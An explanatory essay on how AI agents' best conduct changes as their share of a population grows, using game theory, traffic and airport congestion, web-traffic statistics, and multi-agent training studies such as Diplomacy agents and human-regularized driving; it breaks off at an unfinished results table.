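# How AI agents should behave as their share of a population grows

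## What the question is and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf by taking actions, such as driving a car, buying shares, setting a price or booking a table. So far, most agents have worked among people and have had to fit in with what people do. As agents multiply, each deals more with other agents, and behavior that works while they are rare may not work once they are common. How agents should behave as they grow from a small minority to a majority is partly a question for game theory and traffic engineering, and partly a political one, because somebody has to decide the rules that the majority follows.

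Motorway traffic shows the difficulty. Suppose that drivers follow one another at intervals of two seconds and that one self-driving car keeps three. When the traffic ahead brakes, this car has room to slow gently, and the drivers behind it may hardly have to brake at all. A lane in which a car passes every two seconds carries 1,800 cars an hour, and one three-second car in every thousand lowers that figure by less than one. If every car ran the same program, the lane would carry only 1,200 cars an hour, and at rush hour the other 600 would wait in a queue. When a fraction p of the cars keep the long gap, the flow is 3,600/(2 + p) cars an hour, so each extra one reduces the flow further, while the smoothing it adds presumably gets smaller and smaller. The car drives the same way in every case, but the effect on traffic depends on how many others do the same.

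Other conduct, by contrast, is useful only when many agents adopt it. Cars that exchange radio signals can follow one another very closely, but *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes a study that found a large gain in lane capacity, to about 4,000 vehicles an hour, only when every car had the equipment.

### Overall, local and controlled shares

The AI share, p, is the fraction of a population's members, vehicles, trades or choices that are AI-driven. A mixed group contains both humans and AI agents.

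An agent meets only part of the population, and the local share is the AI share among those it meets. A driverless taxi may work in a district where one car in five is driverless, while the figure for the whole city is one in a hundred. For most of the taxi's decisions, the relevant figure is one in five.

The controlled share is the part of a population that a single decision-maker steers, such as one fleet operator. Ten firms with 5% of a city's cars each produce p = 0.5 and ten controlled shares of 0.05. One firm with half the cars produces the same p and a controlled share of 0.5. The large firm can take account of what its own cars do to one another, and has a reason to. Each small firm treats the other 95% of the traffic more or less as weather. (Ten firms that license the same driving program are an awkward case: nobody steers them jointly, yet their cars act alike.)

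Measured shares now range from a few per cent to well over half, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people count. On the web, bots made 57.4% of the traffic that the network company Cloudflare tracked in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). The share was 68.6% in North America as a whole, 45.5% in the American Midwest and about 15% in Laos. In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported that automated traffic still made up more than half of what reached its customers' sites, with AI agents as the fastest-growing part.

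But not every bot is an AI agent. Rynne Whitnah, an IBM specialist quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, pointed out that scrapers and search-engine indexers have long outnumbered people online, and thought that Cloudflare's tool was largely capturing those. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* cites Cloudflare's own review of 2025, in which AI bots averaged 4.2% of requests for web pages. The AI share has surely risen since then, but it is probably well below 57%. No one can measure it exactly, because no provider sees the entire web and AI agents that work through an ordinary browser often escape detection, as The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* explains. Requests are also a poor measure of how many agents there are. A person shopping for shoes looks at four or five sites, while a chatbot doing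 the same task may, according to SiliconANGLE, search up to 5,000.

Control of this traffic is concentrated. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents on its network in the third quarter of 2026. Two Meta bots made 12.4 billion of them, or 49.7%, so Meta's controlled share of traffic on that network is about half of the AI share.

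AI agents' share is much lower in city ride-hailing. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had 15% of bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix in June 2026, according to estimates by the analytics firm YipitData relayed in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, a Russian news report (Darth Sahara, 2026). An earlier YipitData estimate, which the investment firm BOND reproduced in a slide deck, gave Waymo 27% in San Francisco in April 2025, but it covered only the zone where Waymo then operated. Waymo has since extended its service area, which changed the territory the estimate covers, so the lower number is poor evidence that riders went back to human drivers.

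In California, the AI share of paid rides equals the controlled share because Waymo is the only company selling driverless rides there, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. This differs from the AI share of traffic, since an empty car takes up as much road as a full one. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found in the state regulator's data that nearly half the miles Waymo drives carry no passenger.

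The available figure for trading is narrower, covering only one firm. The Next Web reports that at Alpaca, a brokerage whose customers connect to it through software, calls from AI agents rose from single digits to 30% of monthly volume within one quarter. Alpaca's customers are unusually automated, and the figure counts calls to the broker rather than trades.

Two accurate measures of AI's share in the same setting can differ widely, as music streaming shows. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reported in April that fully AI-generated tracks made up 44% of the streaming service's daily uploads but only 1% to 3% of its streams. By July the upload figure had passed 50% on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). A musician's new song therefore joins a pool of uploads that is about half AI-generated,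 but listeners rarely hear those tracks, partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations.

### Three kinds of game

Game theorists call a situation a game if what each participant gets depends on what the others do. One useful way to sort games is by how the value of an action changes as more participants take it.

In a coordination game, an action becomes more valuable to each person as more people take it. A messaging app, for example, is useful only if one's friends have it. Coordination games give rise to conventions, which are shared ways of acting that each person follows because the others do, such as driving on the left. A convention becomes a norm when people also expect one another to follow it and may enforce it with a fine or a disapproving look.

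In a congestion game, an action becomes less beneficial as more people take it. For example, suppose 100 drivers can each choose between a main road that always takes 30 minutes and a back street that takes 10 minutes plus 0.4 minutes for every car that uses it. The first driver to use the back street gets home in 10.4 minutes, but if all 100 use it, they each take 50 minutes.

In a social dilemma, by contrast, each person gains by making the selfish choice, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when all make it than when none do. At a seated concert, anyone who stands up sees better, but when everyone stands, nobody sees better than before and everyone's legs ache. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-person version, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or exploit them.

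A best response is the action that gives an individual the best result, given what the others are doing. In the two-road example, a driver's best response is to take the back street while fewer than about 50 cars use it, and the main road when more do. An equilibrium is a state in which everyone is giving a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. With 50 cars on each road, both take 30 minutes and no driver has a reason to switch. An equilibrium can be unpleasant, as it is for the standing audience.

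The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a more demanding idea in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy. Once nearly everybody follows such a strategy, a small group that tries anything else does worse. Write E(S, T) for what a player of strategy S earns on meeting a player of T. Then S is stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). In words, newcomers playing T either earn less than established players do against an established player, or earn the same against an established player but less against another newcomer. Driving on the left in Britain and driving on the right in France both pass this test.

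The definition covers only small groups. A handful of AI agents in a human population are such a group, so if the human way of doing things is stable, they lose by departing from it. Once they make up a third of the population, the definition no longer guarantees that they lose. Between these shares there may be a threshold, an AI share at which the best action or the collective outcome changes. If the AI agents stick to their own convention even when they lose by it, there may also be a tipping point, the size of a committed group above which everyone else adopts its convention.

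### Best for whom

The optimal behaviour of an AI agent can mean what is best for the single agent and its client, for whoever controls many agents, or for everyone, including people who never chose to take part. The two-road example shows how much these can differ, even when every car is AI-driven (p = 1).

If each of the 100 cars serves only its own passenger, 50 end up on the back street and every journey takes 30 minutes, so the back street saves nobody any time. If one company runs all 100 cars and tries to minimize its passengers' total travel time, it sends only 25 down the back street. Those take 20 minutes and the other 75 take 30, which cuts the total from 3,000 minutes to 2,750. This is better for the passengers as a group, but any one of the 75 could save more than nine minutes by switching to the back street, and an agent loyal only to that passenger would switch. The company's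 total leaves out the people who live on the back street. If the noise and danger from each passing car are as bad for them, in total, as ten lost minutes are for one person, the best number of cars to send there drops to 12 or 13.

So 50, 25 and about 12 are all right answers for the same street. A study that reports an optimal policy for AI agents has to state whose costs it added up, or readers may mistake a result about one firm's profit for one about the public good. These interests sometimes coincide. For example, a lone car that keeps a long gap gives its passenger a smoother ride and also helps the drivers behind it.

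### Mimicry, norms and the simple proposal

Here, an agent mimics humans if it chooses as a typical human in its position would. It can do this without pretending to be human. For example, a driverless taxi with visible sensors and a company logo deceives nobody by keeping the same distance from other cars as human drivers do. An agent can also pretend to be human without mimicking humans in this sense, as when a chatbot claims to be a person but bargains in a way no person would.

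Whether an agent is disguised or labelled affects how people respond to it, as well as whether it is honest. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues published in 2019. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a human or a bot, and the experimenters told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. This let the researchers separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people believed the partner to be. People cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but this advantage disappeared when they were told they were playing with a bot. Evidence that a behaviour works for a disguised agent is therefore weak evidence that it will work for a labelled one.

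A second distinction is between setting a norm and imposing one. An agent, or its operator, sets a norm by acting in a way that others are free to adopt, and that spreads because they find it worth following. It imposes a norm when it leaves them no workable alternative. One act can do both, to different parties. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, recounts how the company changed its default settings in 2025 so that new websites would turn away bots that collect training data for AI. Website owners could reverse the setting, so for them it was closer to a suggestion, but the companies that ran the bots could not. The more of a population one party controls, the harder it is for that party to set a norm without imposing it, because its volume alone takes away the alternatives.

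One simple proposal is that AI agents should mimic people while the agents are a minority and set the norms once they are the majority. Mimicking people makes sense at first because a newcomer who ignores a convention that everyone else relies on mostly causes conflicts, sometimes including physical collisions. The agents could reasonably set the norms later because many human habits come from human limits, such as slow reactions, and there is little reason to keep those habits on a road or in a market full of machines.

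The proposal nevertheless rests on several assumptions. It fits coordination games best, but copying the majority is bad advice on a crowded back street, where it adds to the congestion. One half may not be the right point for agents to change their behavior, and the change may need to be gradual. Being able to set norms also doesn't entitle a majority to set them, especially when one company steers most of that majority. Finally, an agent can't apply the rule until it knows what to count. For example, fully AI-generated songs are a majority of uploads on a peak day but a tiny minority of what people hear.

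## Why the best choice depends on the AI share

A small example with made-up numbers shows why there are thresholds and why they need not fall at one half. Members of a large population meet in random pairs to agree on a delivery time. The old convention is to telephone, and the new one is to exchange calendar files. Each member of a pair earns 1 if both telephone and 1.5 if both exchange files, because that is quicker. If one telephones and the other sends a file, the delivery never happens and both earn 0. At the start, everybody telephones.

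### Two thresholds

If only one agent switches to files, it earns nothing, because everyone it meets still uses the telephone. This is true even at p = 1, when the whole population is AI agents. They could keep telephoning indefinitely, since that is each agent's best response to the others, even though all of them would do better with files.

Suppose that all the AI agents switch to files together while humans keep telephoning. Each AI agent meets another with probability p, so it earns 1.5p on average. It earned 1 before, so the switch benefits it immediately only if p is above 2/3. Humans who telephone now succeed only with each other and earn 1 − p on average. A human who switches to files earns 1.5p, which is more than 1 − p when p is above 0.4.

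| p | AI agents, using files | Humans, still telephoning | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.825 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

When the AI share is between 0.4 and 2/3, the AI side loses first and gains later. At p = 0.5, the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.625 until humans follow, and then everyone earns 1.5. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how long the humans take. The AI agents earn 0.25 less per meeting than before while they wait, and 0.5 more than before afterwards. If all the humans change at the same moment, the agents come out ahead if the wait takes up less than two-thirds of the period they care about. The humans lose 0.5 per meeting during the wait and gain 0.5 afterwards, so they come out ahead only if the wait takes up less than half of the period.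 A company that considered only its own agents' results could therefore make a change that left people worse off over the whole period.

It could also misread those results. At p = 0.5 the AI agents earn 0.75 and the humans 0.5, so comparing the two groups makes the new convention look successful, even though both earn less than before.

The thresholds depend on the payoffs, not on whether AI agents are a majority. If the payoff from matching on the new convention is b times the payoff from matching on the old one, the AI agents gain immediately when p is above 1/b, and humans gain by following when p is above 1/(1 + b). For a convention three times as good, these thresholds are 1/3 and 1/4. For one that is only 10% better, they are about 0.91 and 0.48.

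Humans follow at 0.4, although the AI agents themselves don't profit until 2/3, because the switch has made telephoning worse. The Stag Hunt, a coordination game described in Sandholm's (2007) *Evolutionary Game Theory*, leaves out this loss to those who don't switch. A hunter who goes after hare always catches one, worth h. Hunting stag is worth more, s, but succeeds only if the partner does the same, so it is the better choice once the share of stag hunters is above h/s. With h = 1 and s = 1.5, that threshold is 2/3 for everyone, because those who keep hunting hare lose nothing when others switch to stag. People who keep telephoning do lose, because they have fewer people to call. Between 0.4 and 2/3, they follow the agents only to escape a loss that the agents caused, which is closer to having a norm imposed on them than to adopting one they like.

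### Invasion barriers and local shares

Telephoning is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Its stability is measured by the invasion barrier, the share of newcomers below which those who keep to the established strategy earn more than the newcomers. Telephoning has a barrier of 0.4 against files. Once everyone uses files, the barrier against a return to the telephone is 0.6, so switching back is harder than switching to files. According to *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2022), every stable strategy in a two-player game has a single barrier that holds against every new strategy. With four players, a stable strategy may have no such barrier, and then for any share, however small, some new strategy can succeed at that share.

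The barrier of 0.4 comes from comparing newcomers with the current established population. Comparing them with their own past would give 2/3. The first comparison is right for a biologist, because natural selection depends on who leaves more offspring. But a person who has hired an AI agent presumably wants to know whether the agent does better than it did last month.

Sometimes which of two strategies does better depends on the size of a third group. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five fighting styles. A "Retaliator" fights with restraint unless attacked. A "Prober-Retaliator" does much the same but occasionally attacks to see if the opponent gives in, and a "Mouse" always flees from an attack. Restraint earns an average of 29 against either a Retaliator or a Mouse, while probing earns 26.9 against a Retaliator and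 56.7 against a Mouse. Probing is therefore the better style once Mice make up more than about 7% of the population, however few animals probe. Similarly, the success of an AI agent that haggles aggressively may depend less on the AI share than on how many people give way at the first push. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the stability of a convention among AI agents also depends on which alternative it faces.

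All of this assumes that members meet at random. Suppose instead that every AI agent has half its meetings with other AI agents and the rest with random members of the population. The AI share of its meetings is then 0.5 + 0.5p, which reaches 2/3 when p is only 1/3. Humans meet AI agents in only 0.5p of their meetings, which doesn't reach 0.4 until p = 0.8. Clustering therefore lets AI agents profit from a new convention at a much lower p, but it gives people less reason to adopt it, so the two conventions can coexist over a wide range of p.

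A different pattern of contact has the opposite effect. Sandholm describes a model by the economist Glenn Ellison in which the members stand in a circle and each deals only with the two nearest neighbors. In the delivery example, if one agent on the circle always uses files, each of its neighbors has one neighbor who uses files and one who telephones. Files then earn that neighbor 1.5 and telephoning earns 1, so it switches to files, then the next one does, and so on around the circle. One agent that always uses files is enough, even in a population of a million. In Sandholm's own version, the worse choice spreads this way. When a stag is worth less than two hares, one hunter who switches to hare leads the others to switch, and everyone ends up with the poorer catch because hare is the safer choice beside a neighbor who might hunt either.

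An overall AI share of 5% therefore says little about whether a convention will hold. What counts is the local share that people at the edge of a cluster face, and on the circle that is one half from the start. (Experimenters have measured tipping points in real groups directly, which is a better guide to their level than arithmetic of this kind.)

### Agents that recognize one another

The AI agents in the example lose money because they send files to people who are waiting for a call. If they could tell AI agents from humans, they could send files to each other and call humans. An AI agent would then earn 1.5 in the fraction p of its meetings that are with other AI agents and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1 + 0.5p. This is more than 1 at any share, so the threshold disappears. Humans would still earn 1 and might not notice the change.

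Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, called this device a secret handshake. His newcomers carry a signal that does not reduce their payoff, and they look for it in everyone they meet. They play the better convention with each other and the established one with anyone who lacks the signal, which protects them while they are rare. Robson concluded that such newcomers would destroy any stable convention that has a lower payoff than another stable one.

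The gain per head of the whole population is 0.5p², because only p of the members gain and each gains 0.5p. That is 0.005 at p = 0.1 and 0.125 at p = 0.5. The gain depends on the square of p because both parties to a meeting have to be AI agents. The same square appears in the capacity of roads on which only some cars can communicate. Recognition is safe, but its benefit is small while p is low. At p = 0.5 it delivers a quarter of what the population would gain if everyone changed to files, and it gives humans no reason to change. It also doesn't help where two conventions can't operate together, as on a road, where a car can't keep left for oncoming humans and right for oncoming machines.

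In the delivery example, no one gains by faking the signal, since someone who gives the handshake and then telephones earns 0. But in a prisoner's dilemma where agents cooperate with whoever gives the signal, an impostor can give it, accept their cooperation and offer none in return. This may be why Robson found that in a single round of the game a better outcome "may be temporarily but not permanently attained". Agents in that game need a signal that others can't copy. Maynard Smith and Price suggested a natural one, the dark fluid that runs down a male elephant's face during musth, a periodic state of frenzy in which other elephants avoid him. A cryptographic credential might be such a signal for software.

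Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found that a handshake also requires a signal that nobody is using yet. If the established population already sends every available signal, newcomers can't recognize each other. With two conventions, this does little harm when there are many signals. If there are ten, and everybody uses the better convention with those who send a different signal and the worse one with those who send the same, the average payoff in the delivery example is 1.45, close to the maximum of 1.5. But with three conventions, worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the population can settle at the same 1.45, and even with thousands of signals it may never reach 2. Anyone who tries the best convention earns 0 from every established member and can't identify the few others trying it. Schlag also noted that if each new group may invent its own signal, new groups can keep arriving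 indefinitely.

Agents can also respond to what a partner does instead of what it is. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, modelled a population with a fixed AI share, p, in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other party's by b. If the AI agents help everybody, a selfish human earns c more than a helpful one at every value of p, since the AI agents treat both alike. If they help only those who help, a helpful human gets b from each AI agent they meet and a selfish one gets nothing. Being helpful then changes a person's payoff by pb − c, which is a gain when p is above c/b. With c = 1 and b = 4, the threshold is one quarter. This threshold counts only payoffs, but people in the model also copy what they see AI agents do, which can favor the agents that help everyone.

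### When copying the majority is the mistake

In congestion games the advice reverses. If habit keeps every human on the main road in the earlier example of 100 cars and two roads, an AI car that mimics them takes 30 minutes while the back street is empty. If all 100p AI cars take the back street, each needs 10 + 0.4 × 100p minutes, or 10 + 40p. The time they save shrinks as p grows and reaches zero at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7 they take 38 minutes and would do better if some of them returned to the main road. AI cars that mimicked people while they were rare and all took the back street once they were a majority would be on the slower road both times.

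The same thing can happen between two parties. In biologists' Hawk-Dove game, which Sandholm includes in his survey, each side either gives way or pushes on. For example, when two cars reach a narrow bridge together, going first is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0. If both give way, they are equally likely to go first, so each earns 1 on average. If both push on, one goes first and the other suffers damage of 8, so the average is −3. Suppose all humans give way and AI cars, which make up a share p of the population, always push on. The AI cars then earn 2 − 5p on average, and the humans earn 1 − p. At p = 0.1, the AI cars earn 1.5 and the humans earn 0.9, whereas both would earn 1 if the AI cars all gave way. Above p = 0.2, the AI cars earn less than 1, and above p = 0.25, they earn less than the humans.

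The population average in this game is 1 − 4p², so the loss is 4% at p = 0.1 and 16% at p = 0.2. The loss grows with the square of p because the real damage comes only when two pushy cars meet. A trial with a few such cars would show a large benefit for their passengers and hardly any harm to anyone.

When a resource is congested, an agent that holds back can help others while leaving itself worse off. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies this problem with cheap electricity as the resource. Two households want to run an appliance at the same time, which pushes up the price, and each pays $500. If one runs its appliance ten hours later, the other pays only $250, but the one that moved bears a cost of $550, including its inconvenience. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, yet neither household wants to move. If they take turns, each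 bears an average cost of $400, which is worthwhile for a household that cares enough about future costs. Software agents that monitor overall demand and prices can make turn-taking more likely. Perera and colleagues found no built-in penalty for households that adopt the agents early, but in some conditions those that never adopt them gain more.

### One controller against many agents

In the delivery example, the AI agents had to switch together. That is hard for independent agents, but a company that runs all of them only has to change the program. Suppose ten firms each have 7% of the population, so p = 0.7. That is above 2/3, so all ten would gain immediately if they switched at once. But a firm that switches alone earns about 0.1 per meeting instead of 1. The first six firms to switch would each lose by it, and the seventh would be the first to gain by joining. One firm with the whole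 70% could switch without going through those losses, and the humans could do little about it.

On a crowded road, central control changes which delays the decision-maker counts. Let x be the number of cars on the road, l(x) the minutes each one takes, and l′(x) the minutes that one more car adds to every journey. An independent agent counts only its own journey, l(x). One more car actually adds l(x) + x·l′(x) minutes to the total travel time, because it also delays everyone else. A company that controls a fraction p of the cars counts the delay to its own cars but ignores the rest, so it counts l(x) + p·x·l′(x). With 50 cars on the back street, an independent agent counts 30 minutes, a company with half of those cars counts 40, and a planner who cared about everyone would count 50.

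Independent drivers can undo the effect of one company keeping its cars off the back street, so traffic doesn't improve steadily as the company's share grows. If the company runs up to half of the 100 cars and keeps them off the back street, independent drivers take their places until 50 cars are there again and every journey takes 30 minutes. The company's restraint shortens journeys only when there are fewer than 50 independent drivers. With 80 cars of its own, the company would send 15 down the back street, where the 20 independents also go, and the journey there would take 24 minutes. This saves 210 minutes in total, and 120 of those go to the independents, who make up a fifth of the traffic.

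Economists have argued over this point for airlines, whose flights delay one another at busy airports. Brueckner (2002) showed in *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* that an airline with an airport to itself takes into account all the congestion it causes, while competing airlines consider only the congestion that affects their own flights. A congestion toll should therefore cover only the delay an airline causes to other airlines. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Airport Congestion*, Brueckner calculated this toll as the damage from one more flight multiplied by one minus the airline's share of flights. An airline with 80% of the flights would pay a fifth of the damage, and one with 20% would pay four-fifths. Brueckner called charging larger airlines lower tolls "a political non-starter".

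The evidence is mixed. Two studies that Brueckner cites, one of them his own, found that for a given number of flights, delays are lower at airports where a few airlines dominate. Joseph Daniel and Katherine Harback studied the hourly pattern of flights at hubs and found them too bunched for the dominant airline to be taking account of the delays it causes itself. They attributed this to small competitors, which would fill any gap it left. Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion* reports at least one such case: when the US aviation regulator persuaded United and American to cut flights at Chicago's O'Hare, other airlines added flights. If small competitors always do this, a large airline has no reason to hold back and should pay the full toll like everyone else. The two-road arithmetic suggests that both findings could be right, but for different airports,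 depending on how much traffic the small competitors can add.

A large share also brings market power. An airline that cuts its flights can charge more for the remaining seats, so it may cut too many. Brueckner notes that the best toll can then be negative, meaning a subsidy. A company with most of a city's driverless taxis would have two reasons to keep some of them off the road: to shorten its passengers' journeys and to raise its fares. Someone watching the traffic couldn't tell which reason was behind it. For airports, Brueckner preferred a fixed number of takeoff and landing slots that airlines receive free and can trade. Airlines can't change the total by trading, and the slots go to the flights that are worth most to them, but the authority still has to choose the number of slots.

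## Agents trained to fit in and agents trained among themselves

The AI agents in the delivery example knew both conventions and only had to choose between them. An agent that learns by trial and error knows only the conventions it encountered in training. Its training partners therefore affect how well it does in a minority and in a majority. Researchers have tested this by placing the same agents first in a minority and then in a majority.

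### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns by playing with and against copies of itself. It starts by acting almost at random. After each batch of games, the training procedure makes the actions that led to good results more likely. This cycle repeats, sometimes for billions of moves. Since every player runs the same program, partners and opponents improve as fast as the learner does, and the AI share stays at 1.

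Self-play is enough for chess, a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, well-designed self-play approaches a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent, provided the game is balanced. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate, because many conventions may work and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that had to invent a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

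In the delivery example, agents that start at random telephone half the time and send files half the time. Telephoning earns 0.5 on average and sending files earns 0.75, so training favors files, and files do better still as more of the copies use them. The agents reach the better convention, which a population of telephoners would never have reached by switching one member at a time. If the two conventions were equally good, luck in the first few games would decide which one the agents learned. An agent that has learned to send files still earns nothing when it meets a person who is waiting for a call. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car trained only to arrive safely may learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

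### One seat or six in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, and they all reveal their orders at the same moment. An order to support another player's attack works only if it matches that attack exactly, so allies have to settle on the same plan without discussing it. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play this version through self-play, without any human data. They then ran games with one agent of one kind and six of another. A player's score is the square of its number of centers divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so seven equal players would average 14.3%.

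SearchBot, an earlier agent, learned from human games and looks one move ahead. A third agent started from human games and then improved through self-play.

| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scores 11.0% when it holds one seat among SearchBots and about 16.5% per seat when it holds six (98.9% in total). SearchBot scores 1.1% when it holds one seat among DORAs and 14.8% per seat when it holds six. The human-started agent is far stronger than SearchBot, yet it does almost as badly among DORAs.

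Some of these gaps reflect skill, since a strong agent can do well despite unfamiliar conventions. DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker imitator of human play. The cleanest comparison is between two DORAs trained by the same method from different random starting points. Each fell well short of 14.3% when it played alone among six copies of the other, with scores of 7.5% and 3.2%. In a two-player version of the game, where nobody needs an ally, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

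SearchBots are only stand-ins for people. When the researchers later had DORA play with six real people, it averaged 13%, close to an equal share, though those players ranged from beginners to experts.

### Training with better partners

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied the problem in a simpler game, based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for serving soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a typical failure in which a person collects only tomatoes, the AI cook ignores this and adds onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

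One remedy is to train an agent with many self-play partners that have settled on different habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tried this with 25 people, and in one kitchen its agent was a better partner for them than an expert human. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also found gains from varied partners, including gains when playing with programs that imitate humans. A person and an AI agent still tend to score lower together than two AI agents do. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested 40 people, attributes this to differences in how well the participants knew the game, so conventions may not explain the whole gap.

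### Staying close to human play

Another remedy uses human data directly. The researcher first trains a model τ to predict what a person would do in each situation. The agent then learns a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, by maximizing

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ), where D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)).

Here u is the agent's expected payoff, and the sum runs over the possible actions a. The divergence D is zero when the agent acts exactly as the human model does, and it grows when the agent often does things that people rarely do. The weight λ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. With a very large λ the agent mimics people, and with λ at zero it only pursues its payoff. In between, the probability of each action is proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ), so the agent follows human habits but departs from them where the gain is big enough.

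Suppose an agent of this kind joins the delivery population, where all the AI agents already use files and all the humans telephone. The human model telephones 95% of the time. At p = 0.4 both methods have the same payoff, so the agent sends files 5% of the time, like the model. With λ = 0.2, this rises to 69% at p = 0.7 and 99% when everyone else uses files. With λ = 1, it rises to only 10% and 19%, so even when everyone else uses files, the agent mostly telephones partners who no longer answer. The agent prefers files only when p is above 0.4 + 1.18λ, a threshold that rises with the weight λ.

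This is a reason to lower the weight as the AI share rises. While nearly every partner is human, the penalty does little harm and protects the agent from odd habits it picked up in training. Later, it makes the agent keep a habit that few of its partners share. But two companies that drop the human model separately could end up like the two DORAs, with agents that can't work together. Rival companies can share human behavior as a reference point without negotiating, and they would need another one before giving it up.

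Bakhtin and colleagues used this method in 2022 to build a Diplomacy agent called Diplodocus. It predicts the other players using weights that keep them fairly close to human habits, but the weight for its own moves is very low except on the first turn, so it plays a good reply to people instead of copying them. In a tournament with 62 people, with one AI player and six humans in each game, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26% over 50 games each. An agent trained purely to exploit a model of human play averaged 23%. These averages are uncertain by about four points, so the tournament can't show which of the three is best, but all of them did much better than DORA, which averaged 13%.

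With separate weights, an agent could also respond to a rising AI share by updating what it expects of its partners, which would then change its own behavior. The tournament didn't test how well this would work, since no game had more than one AI player.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and tested it successfully with people, but the method needed a lot of human data. Driving research has since reduced that need. *SPACeR* (2025) kept self-driving agents close to a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues used only 30 minutes of recorded driving and about 60 years of simulated self-play. Their agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with a penalty for deviating from a model of human driving.

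They tested the agents in 10,000 short traffic scenes, first among copies of themselves and then among recorded human drivers. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision.

| Training | Among copies | Among recorded humans | Of which the agent's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Imitation of 52 days of human data | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

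The imitator drove the most like a human but did worst among its own copies, where it also left the road in more than half the scenes. Small errors can lead an imitator into situations its human data never covered, and when every car is an imitator, each car's errors probably lead to more errors by the others. So imitating humans may fail when AIs make up a large share of the population, even if the human convention is good.

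Training agents only to be a minority causes a similar problem. Agents that practiced against recorded human drivers caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with those drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves.

The human data made cars safer in both settings, which is a reason to keep using it once every car is automated. But agents trained with it also took longer to finish a scene, about 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for self-play alone, because they left larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Whether that caution is worth the extra time at p = 1 depends on traffic flow, which the study didn't measure.

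### Visitors, residents and copies

A carmaker doesn't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or will make up most of the traffic. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to introduce Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that have learned a game together. In visitor mode, the tested agents are a minority among unfamiliar ones and usually have to pick up the local conventions. In resident mode, they are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In universalization mode, a version of the moral question "what if everyone behaved like that?", every player uses the same policy.

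The table gives rewards per tested agent for A3C, a standard learning algorithm. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, and a range covers results from several tests.

| Game | In training | Resident | Visitor | Universalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
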